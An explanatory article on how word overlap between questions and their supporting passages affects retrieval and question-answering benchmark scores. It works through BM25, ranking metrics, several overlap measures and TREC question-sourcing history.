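# Word overlap between questions and their source pages in retrieval and question-answering benchmarks

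## How retrievers are tested and why shared words matter

A retrieval benchmark tests search systems using a set of questions, a collection of texts to search, and labels recording which text answers which question. Many benchmarks use Wikipedia as the collection. A system scores well when it places the labelled text near the top of its results. The score depends partly on how the questions are phrased, because when a question repeats words from the page that answers it, a system can easily find that page by searching for those words.

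Retrieval benchmarks test the retriever, which ranks the passages or pages of a collection for a given question. In a full question-answering system, a reader (today usually a large language model) then produces an answer from the top few passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used a set-up that is still typical. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, removed tables, lists and infoboxes, and cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. For a question such as "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?", the retriever had to rank a passage containing the answer among its top 20 or top 100. The passage that a benchmark counts as containing the answer is called the supporting passage, or the supporting page if the benchmark works with whole pages.

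### BM25, worked by hand

BM25 is the standard word-matching formula, and nearly every retrieval paper uses it as a baseline. It dates from the 1990s and exists in many slightly different versions. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, compared eight of them on three newspaper collections and found no significant difference in quality. The version below comes from Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) sets it out in the same form:

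$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{w,d}}{f_{w,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{avgdl}\right)}$$

Each word *w* of the question *q* adds something to the score of passage *d*, and the amount is a product of two factors.

The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF) weight. *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n<sub>w</sub>* is the number that contain the word, so a rare word gets a high weight and a word found almost everywhere gets a weight close to zero. The "1 +" keeps the weight positive. The original formula lacks it, so a word found in more than half the passages lowers the score of any passage containing it.

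The fraction depends on how often the word occurs in the passage, *f<sub>w,d</sub>*. If the word is absent, the fraction is zero, even if the passage contains a synonym. Each repetition raises the fraction by less than the one before. With *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.53, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92. The setting *k*<sub>1</sub> controls how fast the fraction levels off, and *b* controls how heavily the formula discounts passages that are long (|*d*|) compared with the average (*avgdl*). The example uses the same settings as Karpukhin and colleagues, *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4.

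Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages averaging 10 words, and someone asks "Who built the lighthouse at Varnholm?" (the place and the passages are invented). One eight-word passage answers the question: "Ida Krol constructed the Varnholm beacon in 1871." A twelve-word passage mentions the lighthouse but doesn't say who built it: "Painters visit Varnholm because the lighthouse there resembles an old Dutch lighthouse." The calculation leaves out "who", "the" and "at" because they are too common to matter.

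For the Krol passage, the length term is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.828, so one occurrence of a word counts for 1/1.828 = 0.547. For the longer painters passage, the term is 0.972, so one occurrence counts for 0.507 and two for 0.673.

| Question word | Passages containing it | IDF weight | Krol passage | Painters passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholm | 4 | 5.40 | 2.96 | 2.74 |
| lighthouse | 20 | 3.89 | 0 | 2.62 |
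| built | 200 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.96 | 5.36 |

BM25 ranks the useless passage first. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. The person asking has to guess the words the writer of the answer used.

The same person could instead ask "Who constructed the Varnholm beacon?" If "constructed" occurs in 60 passages (weight 2.81) and "beacon" in 10 (weight 4.56), the Krol passage scores 6.98 and the painters passage stays at 2.74. The collection, the formula and the fact being asked for are the same as before, but the question's wording is now closer to the page's.

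### Dense retrievers and re-rankers

A dense retriever compares vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. A neural network turns every passage into a vector in advance. When a question arrives, a network turns it into a vector too, and the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector come first. Karpukhin and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers. They gave the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers: a trained network can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together, while BM25 gives the pair nothing. (The passage does share "lord of the rings" with the question, but so do a great many others.)

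A re-ranker is slower than a first-stage retriever but usually more accurate. It processes the question and one passage together in a single network, so it can compare each word of the question with each word of the passage. Doing this for 21 million passages per question would be too slow, so a re-ranker only reorders what a first retriever has found. In *BEIR*, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) had a re-ranker reorder BM25's top 100 passages. It beat plain BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets but took about 450 milliseconds per question, while the dense retrievers took under 20. Current models are much stronger, but re-rankers still depend on the first retriever. If BM25 ranks the supporting passage 101st, the re-ranker never receives it, so a re-ranker on top of BM25 inherits some of BM25's reliance on shared words.

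### Recall@k and nDCG@10

Recall@k is the share of a question's supporting passages that appear in the top *k* results. It ignores their order. The other common measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for higher places. In the form that *LaPraDoR* (2022) sets out, with *r<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if the result at rank *i* is a supporting passage and 0 otherwise:

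$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

nDCG@10 is DCG@10 divided by IDCG@10, the DCG@10 of a perfect ranking, so it lies between 0 and 1. Thakur and colleagues chose it for all their datasets because it accounts for rank and works with graded relevance labels.

If one retriever ranks a question's two supporting passages 1st and 4th, and another ranks them 9th and 10th, both have a Recall@10 of 1. Their nDCG@10 scores differ. The perfect ranking has a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The first retriever's DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43, so its nDCG@10 is 0.88. The second's DCG is 0.30 + 0.29 = 0.59, so its nDCG@10 is 0.36.

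The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In *Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Indian knowledge systems, BM25 ranks a correct passage first for the question "What is Jatharagni?" but finds only 1 of the 21 supporting passages in its top 20, a recall of 4.8%. That would satisfy someone who wanted one good starting point but would leave someone collecting the evidence with almost none of it.

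Karpukhin and colleagues reported a looser measure, top-k accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains the answer. It equals recall@k when each question has a single supporting passage and the labels are exact.

### When shared words become a confound

If no other passage outscores the two in the Varnholm example, BM25's nDCG@10 on that question is 0.63 with the first wording and 1 with the second. BM25 would score very high on a benchmark made of questions like the second, but those scores would reflect the question writers' choice of words more than the retriever's ability.

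A confound is a property of the test items that affects scores but isn't part of the ability being measured. Word overlap can affect scores. In *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of formulation patents with machine-written questions, BM25 scores 0.192 on the quarter of questions that overlap least with their passages and 0.508 on the quarter that overlap most. Dense retrievers also benefit. *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022) sorted questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, into five groups by overlap, and every retriever tested did better where overlap was higher. Overlap therefore raises every retriever's absolute score, but it distorts a comparison only when it raises one retriever's score more than another's.

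The best-known case of such a distortion is SQuAD, a set of questions that annotators wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained beat BM25 by 78.4% to 59.1% in top-20 accuracy, but on SQuAD it lost, 63.2% to 68.8%. They suggested that SQuAD's high overlap gave BM25 "a clear advantage". In *MultiReQA*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured 56% token overlap between question and surrounding text in SQuAD, against 37% in Natural Questions. But Karpukhin and colleagues also offered a second reason, that SQuAD draws on only about 500 articles, which makes its training data lopsided. Because SQuAD differs from Natural Questions in both ways, their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

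Shared words are not a flaw in themselves. People who search often know the right name, and a retriever that ignored an exact name would be a bad one. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, wrote that overlap "is ultimately a very useful feature for retrieval". They trained a dense retriever to match a sentence to the text around it, and in a tenth of the examples they left the sentence in that text so that the model would learn to match words as well as meanings. They also criticized the "artificially large lexical overlap" in SQuAD, because its annotators saw the paragraph while writing questions and used more of its words than people without the paragraph would.

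Word overlap is a confound when a benchmark has more or less of it than the real use it represents. Too little overlap deserves as much attention as too much. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested search over company documents, where questions contain exact names and terms, and the misleading documents are similar in meaning but factually wrong. Even after paraphrasing, BM25 scored 63.9% and 60.1% in two settings, against 51.8% and 49.9% for dense retrieval. The test used only about 150 questions, but the direction of the result is plausible. A benchmark that removed every shared term would understate how well BM25 works for the people it suits.

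A quick check of word overlap is to count how often BM25 ranks a supporting passage first. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports low figures for two benchmarks, including 22.7% for QASPER, the harder of the two, whose questions people wrote. It concludes that the questions are worded very differently from their evidence. A low figure does show that word matching alone does not solve a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of low overlap, because BM25 ranks passages against each other. If fifty passages in a collection use the same vocabulary, a question can closely copy the wording of its page and BM25 can still rank one of the other forty-nine first.

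### Three numbers called a match score

Papers on question answering use "match" for three quantities that have little to do with each other. In the Varnholm example they look like this:

| Number | What it compares | Varnholm example |
|---|---|---|
| Question–page overlap | The question with its supporting page or passage | 1 of 3 content words in the first wording, 3 of 3 in the second |
| Mapping score | The supporting text in the annotators' copy of Wikipedia with the text in the benchmark's copy | How closely the Krol sentence survives in a later edition of the page |
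| Answer-string match | The answer with a retrieved passage | Whether a passage contains "Ida Krol" |

Question–page overlap is the only one of the three that depends on the question's wording, so rewording the question changes it but not the other two. It can be measured in several ways, which differ in how they count and weight words.

Because Wikipedia keeps changing, *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) moved eleven datasets onto one copy of it. A mapping score measures how closely an item's original supporting text matches text in that copy, and test items without a close enough match were dropped. A strict threshold for this score is a sign of careful labelling, but it doesn't limit how much a question copies from its page.

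Checking whether a retrieved passage contains the answer string is an easy way to mark it right or wrong, but the check can accept passages that don't answer the question. For the lighthouse question, it would accept "Ida Krol was born in a fishing village."

Overlap between test and training questions, where a test question or its answer already appears in the training data, is separate from all three. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three popular benchmarks and found that between 58% and 72% of test answers also occur in the training data. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions they annotated had a paraphrase there, usually one that differed by a word or two. Repeated questions can favour trained systems, because BM25 learns nothing from training questions beyond its two settings, whereas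 words shared with the page tend to favour BM25. The question-answering system that Karpukhin and colleagues built on their dense retriever correctly answered 69.4% of the repeated questions in Natural Questions, and 19.3% of the questions whose answers never occur in the training data.

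## Measuring how far a question matches its page

Researchers calculate the word overlap between a question and its page in at least six ways. The same question can have high overlap under one formula and low overlap under another, so an overlap figure means little without its formula.

*WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) pairs real questions from Bing's search logs with the Wikipedia pages that users clicked on. The question "Who wrote second Corinthians?" is paired with the page "Second Epistle to the Corinthians", which has a two-sentence summary. The first sentence gives the book's shorter names, "Second Corinthians" and "2 Corinthians" (the latter after "written as"), and its place as the eighth book of the New Testament. The second contains the answer, that Paul the Apostle and Timothy "wrote this epistle" to the church at Corinth.

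### Counting the shared words

The simplest measure is the share of the question's words that also occur in the text. Let *Q* be the set of different content words in the question, meaning the words left after removing stop words (very common ones such as "who" and "the"), and let *D* be the same for the text:

$$\text{share}(Q,D)=\frac{|Q\cap D|}{|Q|}$$

The Corinthians question has three content words: "wrote", "second" and "Corinthians". The answer sentence contains only "wrote", because "Corinth" is a different word from "Corinthians". The title contains two of the three, and the summary paragraph contains all three.

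This formula treats the three words alike, although "second" occurs on a huge number of pages and "Corinthians" on few. The IDF-weighted share gives rare words more influence:

$$\text{weighted share}(Q,D)=\frac{\sum_{w\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(w)}{\sum_{w\in Q}\text{IDF}(w)}$$

With invented IDF weights of 2 for "wrote", 1.5 for "second" and 9 for "Corinthians", which total 12.5, the answer sentence scores 2/12.5 = 16% and the title scores 10.5/12.5 = 84%. The last column of the table gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

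| Text | Shared words | Share of question words | IDF-weighted share | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page title | second, Corinthians | 67% | 84% | 0.50 |
| Opening sentence | second, Corinthians | 67% | 84% | 0.15 |
| Answer sentence | wrote | 33% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Whole summary paragraph | all three | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

The answer sentence ranks last on every measure. A system that has to pick the right sentence from this page can't rely on shared words, because the opening sentence matches better and doesn't contain the answer. A retriever that ranks whole paragraphs or pages has a much easier job. Overlap figures for a retrieval benchmark should therefore use the unit that the retriever ranks, usually a passage or a page. Long texts inflate the share, because a page of several thousand words will contain some of any question's words by chance, and the formula doesn't correct for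 this.

In WikiQA, 20.3% of answer sentences have no content word in common with their question. Yang and colleagues give the example "How did Seminole war end?", where the answer sentence says that the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to the United States. The sentence doesn't contain "Seminole", "war" or "end", so its overlap is zero whether or not the words are weighted.

How much the weights matter depends on the competing texts. Yang and colleagues used plain and IDF-weighted counts of shared words to pick the answer sentence from a page's summary, and weighting raised mean average precision (a ranking score from 0 to 1) only from 0.489 to 0.510. *Looking Under the Hood*, a 2001 paper on diagnosing question-answering systems, found no gain on a dataset where the candidate sentences all came from one document. A likely reason is that a topic word can be rare in the wider collection but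 common on its own page, so it does little to distinguish that page's sentences from each other. When the competitors are 21 million passages on every subject, the same word is the main thing that separates the right page from the rest.

The 2001 paper also has a useful result about what weights cannot do. If the words that one candidate shares with the question are a subset of the words that a rival shares, no choice of weights can put that candidate ahead. In the Varnholm example, no reweighting could have rescued the Krol passage, because the painters passage had its one shared word and another besides. (BM25 also takes repeats and passage length into account, so it can occasionally break this rule.)

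### Matching the title

Title match compares the question with the page's title *T* alone. It is usually measured as the share of the title's words that appear in the question, |*Q* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|. A stricter version counts a match only if the question contains the entire title.

The measure detects matches that sentence-level overlap misses. Another WikiQA question is "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?", and the answer sentence gives the dates of the series' run on CBS. The question and answer sentence share no content words, but the question contains the page's whole title. If the answer to the Seminole question were on a page called "Seminole Wars", the title would also make that page easy to find.

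Title match misses questions that use another name for the subject. The Corinthians question lacks the word "Epistle", so it fails the stricter test even though it's clear which book it means. The measure also can't distinguish between passages from the same page, since they share a title. It matters only if the retriever has access to titles. *Dhara Bench* indexes only the passage text for BM25, so a title word helps there only if the passage repeats it.

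### Choosing what to divide by

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts together:

$$J(Q,D)=\frac{|Q\cap D|}{|Q\cup D|}$$

In the Corinthians example, this gives the title 2/4 = 0.50 and the paragraph 3/22 = 0.14, although the paragraph contains all three of the question's content words and the title contains only two. The paragraph's score is the highest possible for three content words against 22. Against a page with 1,000 different words, the maximum would be 0.003, and differences in score between pages would mostly reflect their length.

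Jaccard works better when the two texts are of similar length. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) used it to compare pairs of scientific sentences, and *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) used an IDF-weighted version to compare the keyword lists of two decisions. Jaccard can also be a fair stand-in for BM25 in a small collection of short texts. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) matched instructions to the buttons and fields on a screen, with a median of 62 candidates per screen, and Jaccard's top-1 accuracy was within a few points of BM25's. With so few candidates, the IDF weights are coarse, and without informative weights BM25 is little more than a word count adjusted for length. A Wikipedia collection is much larger and its texts are longer, so Jaccard is a weaker substitute for BM25 there.

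Dividing the number of shared words by the length of the question instead of the length of the answer can reverse a comparison between benchmarks. In *Analysis of Wikipedia-based Corpora for Question Answering*, Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi (2018) counted the words that questions share with their answers in four datasets, then divided the count by each length separately. They also combined the two shares, *a* and *b*, into an F-score, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either share is low.

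| | WikiQA | SelQA | SQuAD | InfoboxQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average question length (words) | 6.44 | 11.11 | 11.33 | 9.35 |
| Average length of a candidate answer (words) | 25.36 | 25.31 | 27.86 | 9.22 |
| Overlap divided by question length | 46.72% | 32.79% | 32.27% | 26.80% |
| Overlap divided by answer length | 11.05% | 16.98% | 12.15% | 35.70% |
| F-score | 16.96% | 20.19% | 16.54% | 28.09% |
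| Right paragraph in Lucene's top 5 | 12.47% | 34.07% | 35.08% | – |

WikiQA has the highest overlap of the four datasets when shared words are divided by question length, and the lowest when they are divided by answer length. InfoboxQA, whose answers are single lines from Wikipedia's fact boxes, has the lowest by question length and the highest by answer length. These rankings mostly reflect differences in length. Multiplying average overlap by average question length gives roughly 3.0 shared words per question for WikiQA and 3.7 for SQuAD, but WikiQA ranks higher by question length because its questions are short search queries. The two datasets have nearly equal F-scores.

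For retrieval, question length is the more sensible divisor, because BM25 adds up the contributions of the question's words. But a higher share doesn't always make the right paragraph easier to find, as the last row of the table shows. Jurczyk and colleagues used Lucene to search 28.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, with a mapping score to decide which paragraph was right. Lucene found the right paragraph least often for WikiQA, the dataset with the highest share. They attribute this to WikiQA's short questions, which give the search engine too few words to work with. Three shared words are half of a six-word question, but a great many paragraphs can contain them.

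The choice of text to compare with the question matters as much as the divisor. Guo and colleagues reported 56% for SQuAD, comparing the question with the text surrounding the answer. The 2018 figure of 32% is for the answer sentence, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Deciding when two words are the same

Stop words can create overlap out of nothing. With every word counted, the *I Love Lucy* question shares "on" and "the" with its answer sentence, 2 of 9 words or 22%. Without stop words the figure is zero. Removing them has a cost too, since most lists include "I", which is part of this title. "How I Met Your Mother" would shrink to "met" and "mother". (Yang and colleagues had to filter that title out of their search logs because it looks like a question.)

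Stemming cuts off word endings so that "wars" and "war" count as one word. Porter stemming, a common method for English, doesn't match "wrote" with "written" or "Corinth" with "Corinthians". Lemmatisation, which looks up each word's dictionary form, would match "wrote" with "written". The opening sentence of the Corinthians summary would then match all three question words but still wouldn't contain the answer.

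The safest choice is to process words for the overlap count exactly as the benchmark's BM25 baseline does. *Dhara Bench* removes stop words and applies Porter stemming to both questions and passages for BM25. Sharon and Hope lowercased the text, removed stop words and applied stemming before computing Jaccard scores, to match their BM25 set-up. Counting unstemmed words when BM25 matches stems will understate the overlap that BM25 can use.

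Measuring word overlap takes more care in languages with more inflection than English. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested BM25 and nine dense retrievers on classical Arabic poetry. Arabic text usually omits short-vowel marks, but one of their two poetry collections includes them, so the same word can be spelled differently in a question and a verse. They removed the marks from all the text, and for BM25 and the overlap counts they also merged variant forms of certain letters.

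Those steps had large effects even on dense retrievers. Stripping the marks raised recall@5 for one of them, jina-v3, from 0.178 to 0.523, but merging the letters as well lowered it to 0.434. Word counting and dense retrieval therefore worked best with different versions of the text, so the researchers kept both. Their overlap formula still compares whole words. Arabic attaches the article and many pronouns to the word, so a question and a poem can use the same noun without a match. In such a language, a low overlap figure may partly reflect grammar, and English stop-word lists and stemmers don't help.

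### Shared phrases and ROUGE-L

None of the measures so far takes account of word order. A builder who suspects that questions copy their source can look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\text{n-gram share}=\frac{|\text{n-grams}(Q)\cap\text{n-grams}(D)|}{|\text{n-grams}(Q)|}$$

A shared run of three or four words is better evidence of copying than shared single words, because it seldom arises by chance. But matching runs misses a question that keeps every rare word of its page in a different order. It also works poorly for short questions. The phrase "Second Corinthians" appears in the summary's opening sentence but not in the title, which has "Epistle to the" between the two words.

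The required run length can also change a conclusion. Zouak and colleagues labelled a question as quoting if it shared a run of three or more words with its poem. Of the 244 questions in one set, 80 met that threshold, while 146 would have met a two-word threshold and 24 a five-word one. On questions below the two-word threshold, their strongest dense retriever beat BM25 in recall@5 by 0.571 to 0.429. Below the three-word threshold the scores were close, 0.646 to 0.622, and below the five-word threshold BM25 was slightly ahead. A longer required run leaves more questions with shorter copied phrases in the "non-quoting" group, and BM25 does well on those.

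ROUGE-L, from a family of measures for grading machine-written summaries, allows gaps. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If that sequence has *L* words, and the question and text have *m* and *n* words in total:

$$R=\frac{L}{m},\qquad P=\frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the Corinthians question and the title, the sequence is "second … Corinthians", so *L* = 2, *m* = 4, *n* = 5 and the score is 0.44. The summary paragraph also contains "wrote", but only after "Second Corinthians", so *L* is still 2. Because the paragraph has 56 words, its score is 0.07. ROUGE-L therefore has the same problem with long texts as Jaccard, and it's best to report *R* alone or to compare the question with one sentence at a time. ROUGE-2, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calculates it, is the same kind of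 F-score for two-word runs.

Phrase measures are most useful as filters. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* screened its machine-written questions with ROUGE-L and four-word runs. Phrase measures are weaker as predictors of what a retriever will find. When Sharon and Hope replaced standard BM25 with bigram and trigram versions, the scores fell on all three of their tasks. On the largest, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right sentence's rank, counting only the top ten) fell from 17.6% to 14.6% with bigrams and 13.0% with trigrams.

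### The MADQA n-gram check

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF documents, and used n-grams to argue that keyword matching can't solve it. The check removed stop words and question words such as "which" and "describe". It then found which of the 18,619 pages contained at least one of the question's n-grams, and measured what share of those pages were supporting pages (precision) and what share of the supporting pages were among them (recall).

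| | Median pages matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4,125 | 0.03% | 99% |
| Two-word runs | 24 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Three-word runs | 1 | 1.9% | 51% |

The paper concluded that single words match too many pages, that three-word runs miss too many, and that the benchmark therefore requires semantic understanding. The precision figures can't support that conclusion. If 4,125 pages contain some word of the question and one page is right, precision is 1/4,125, or 0.024%, however closely the right page matches the question. But search engines rank pages. BM25 scores each one by a weighted sum of the question words it contains, so a page with four of the question's rare words ranks far above a page that only contains "report". The precision figures would be the same even if the supporting page ranked first for every question.

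The recall column even suggests the opposite if its values are read as overlap figures. About 86% of supporting pages contain a two-word phrase from their question, and half contain a three-word phrase. Only a third of the Arabic poetry questions that people wrote to imitate a half-remembered poem passed a similar test. The comparison is loose, because a PDF page can be much longer than a poem and the MADQA check dropped stop words before forming its phrases.

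The paper's other results also show that word matching can find the pages. People who searched the collection with a BM25 tool found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time and answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 82.2% with a BM25 tool, compared with 78.6% using Google's file search. The people and the model chose their own keywords, and the people could use exact phrases and wildcards, so the results don't establish how BM25 would do with the questions as written. Testing that would require submitting each question unchanged and recording where the supporting page ranks.

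### The rank BM25 gives the supporting passage

With *d*⁺ as the supporting passage, its rank is one more than the number of passages that score higher:

$$\text{rank}(q)=1+\left|\{d:\text{BM25}(q,d)>\text{BM25}(q,d^{+})\}\right|$$

Researchers can report the share of a benchmark's questions with rank 1, or the average of 1/rank. Unlike the other measures, the rank reflects IDF weights, repeated words, passage length and competing passages together, so it is the best single measure of whether word matching would have solved the task.

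A page's rank is a poor measure of how closely its wording matches the question. A page can rank low even when the question copies it closely, if many other passages are similar. A single very rare name can also put a passage first even if the question shares no other word with it. Adding passages to the collection can change the rank too, even though the question stays the same.

Defining overlap by BM25 rank is also circular when the goal is to evaluate BM25. If "high overlap" means a good BM25 rank, BM25 is certain to do well on high-overlap questions. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem with shared phrases, where BM25's drop on non-quoting questions is "almost true by construction". Researchers who group questions by overlap should define the groups by a word count and keep BM25's rank as an outcome.

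Comparing a question's overlap with its source passage and with a competing passage gives a better idea of how much word matching will help than the source overlap alone. *FormBench* made this comparison for 1,500 of its patent questions. On average, the source passage contained 0.687 of a question's IDF-weighted vocabulary, and a hard negative (a deliberately similar but wrong passage) contained 0.282.

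### Word overlap and embedding similarity as predictors

Dense retrievers compare vectors, so their natural counterpart to word overlap is embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and the text's. Zouak and colleagues compared how well the two measures predict retrieval results. They indexed each poem once by its verses and once by a language model's short prose explanations of each verse. This changed the wording that a question could match but kept the question and its target poem the same. For each question, they recorded the changes in the share of question words found in the text, in embedding similarity and in retrieval success.

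The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall in exactly the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. On 258 questions that describe a poem in abstract terms, BM25's change in success had a correlation of 0.61 with the change in word overlap and 0.35 with the change in embedding similarity. Embedding similarity was the better predictor for all nine dense retrievers. For the strongest of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the correlation was 0.32 with embedding similarity and 0.17 with word overlap. On the other set, of 244 questions, embedding similarity was the better predictor for eight of the nine.

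These are correlations between changes, so they describe the effect of changing the searchable text, and apply only indirectly to which questions are easy in the first place. Some of the gaps are small (0.36 against 0.32 for one dense retriever), and the wording of classical verse is much further from that of modern questions than Wikipedia's is. The model gte was both one of the models compared and the source of the embedding similarities, which inflates its figure of 0.60, but the pattern holds without it.

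The correlations with word overlap were also positive for every dense retriever, ranging from 0.17 to 0.37. In a separate analysis of all 502 questions, Zouak and colleagues modelled each system's success from three overlap measures (the share of question words, the longest shared run and the quoted fraction) and controls such as question length. The overlap measures accounted for 59% to 85% of the variation the model explained, for dense retrievers as well as BM25.

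Embedding similarity takes far more compute than word overlap. *Beyond Confidence*, which scored search agents' answers by how closely their text matched the documents they had retrieved, put the difference at about five orders of magnitude. Embedding similarity is still practical to calculate for a benchmark of a few thousand questions, and it captures something word overlap doesn't, because a question that shares few words with its page can still lie very close to it in a dense retriever's vector space. The embedding model should not be one of the retrievers under test, to avoid the problem with gte.

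## Questions written with and without sight of the page

Counting shared words requires finished questions, a collection and some code. Finding out what the question writers had in front of them is easier and can be done earlier. People who write a question while reading the text that answers it tend to reuse its words and ask about details that only a reader of that text would know of. Such questions are usually called back-formulated. Sakai, Saito and colleagues (2004) wrote a two-page conference paper on the problem, *The effect of back-formulating questions in question answering evaluation*, but organisers of question-answering contests had run into it five years earlier.

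### TREC-8 and TREC-9

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly series of search contests called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). TREC-8, in 1999, was the first with a question-answering track. Systems searched a large collection of mostly news articles and returned a few short snippets for each question, with the most promising first.

Of the 200 questions in TREC-8, 49 came from assessors who worked from the documents. NIST's staff removed "extremely obvious back-formations", questions that plainly reworded a document's text, but milder ones could remain. Elworthy pointed out in *Question Answering using a large NLP System* that the TREC-8 question "What is the brightest star visible from Earth?" would be answered by a sentence containing "Sirius, the brightest star visible from Earth". The question shares all four of its content words with that sentence,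 in the same order. The question's writer may never have seen the sentence, but someone who had would have written much the same question.

In 2000, NIST turned to search logs for the TREC-9 questions. NIST's *Source of Questions* lists 186 questions taken word for word from the logs of Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, 314 based on ideas from the log of the search engine Excite, and 193 rewordings of questions already in the set. Nobody consulted the documents while creating the questions, and assessors checked afterwards that the collection contained an answer. NIST supplied part of the wording itself because the logs held too few well-formed questions. A year later, according to NIST's *Question Source*, the questions came directly from the logs of MSNSearch and AskJeeves, filtered for question words and then selected by hand.

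*The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions in TREC-8 and about 65% in TREC-9. The five-point drop understates how much harder TREC-9 was, because systems had improved in the meantime and the 65% came from one exceptional entry, Southern Methodist University's Falcon. The next best systems answered about 42%, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2000). Voorhees called TREC-9 "considerably harder" because it used real users' questions.

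A single system that ran on both sets gives a cleaner comparison. Elworthy's was a Microsoft Research entry that used BM25 to find documents and a language parser to pick out answers. Its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.357 to 0.196 when answers could be 50 bytes long, and from 0.425 to 0.264 when they could be 250 bytes long. Elworthy also broke down the longer-answer scores by type of question, under the more lenient of TREC-9's two marking schemes:

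| Type of question | TREC-8: number | TREC-8: score | TREC-9: number | TREC-9: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is … | 39 | 0.52 | 211 | 0.20 |
| Which X does Y | 28 | 0.38 | 92 | 0.16 |
| Who is … | 28 | 0.55 | 52 | 0.30 |
| Where | 21 | 0.44 | 71 | 0.37 |
| When | 18 | 0.38 | 47 | 0.45 |
| All questions | 200 | 0.425 | 682 | 0.274 |

Elworthy's system scored lower on TREC-9 because it did worse within question types, not because TREC-9 had a much larger share of "what" questions. Weighting its TREC-8 score for each type by the number of TREC-9 questions of that type gives 0.43, almost exactly the original score. Elworthy had developed the system on TREC-8's questions, and its rules didn't suit the new ones. In TREC-8, every "who" question asked for a name that fitted a description, such as "Who is the richest person in the world?" TREC-9 also had questions that asked for a description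 of a named person, such as "Who is Desmond Tutu?", and the system had no rule for answering them.

NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists two other changes that year, a larger document collection and a new requirement that the cited document support the answer. The support requirement lowered this system's score only slightly, from 0.274 to 0.264. The effect of the larger collection is unknown.

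The TREC comparison is good evidence that questions from people who haven't seen the documents are harder, but only weak evidence that lower word overlap is the reason. Nobody reported the overlap in either year, and the scores are for whole systems, so they don't show how much worse retrieval became. Elworthy measured the retriever alone on TREC-8, where the top 100 documents included a correct answer for 92% of the questions, but gave no matching figure for TREC-9.

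"Who is Desmond Tutu?" also shows that a user's question can be hard despite high overlap, as WikiQA's short questions were. Many news stories mention Tutu in passing, and nothing in the question helps BM25 distinguish them from a page about him. Laszlo, Kosseim and Lapalme, whose system also ran in TREC-9, reported trouble with short definition questions, which they thought real users were most likely to ask.

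### A checklist of three questions

Lee and colleagues turned this sort of audit into a checklist in 2019, when they introduced their dense retriever. For each of five datasets, they asked whether the question writer already knew the answer, whether the writer had seen the evidence (the text containing the answer), and whether an annotator needed a search tool or something similar to find the answer afterwards.

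Natural Questions contains queries to Google Search, and WebQuestions contains questions sampled from Google's autocomplete suggestions. CuratedTrec, which descends from the TREC contests, uses questions from search logs. The people who asked the questions in these three datasets wanted to know the answers, so annotators had to look for them. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions from the web, whose writers knew the answers but didn't start from a particular page. SQuAD's question writers knew the answer and had the source paragraph.

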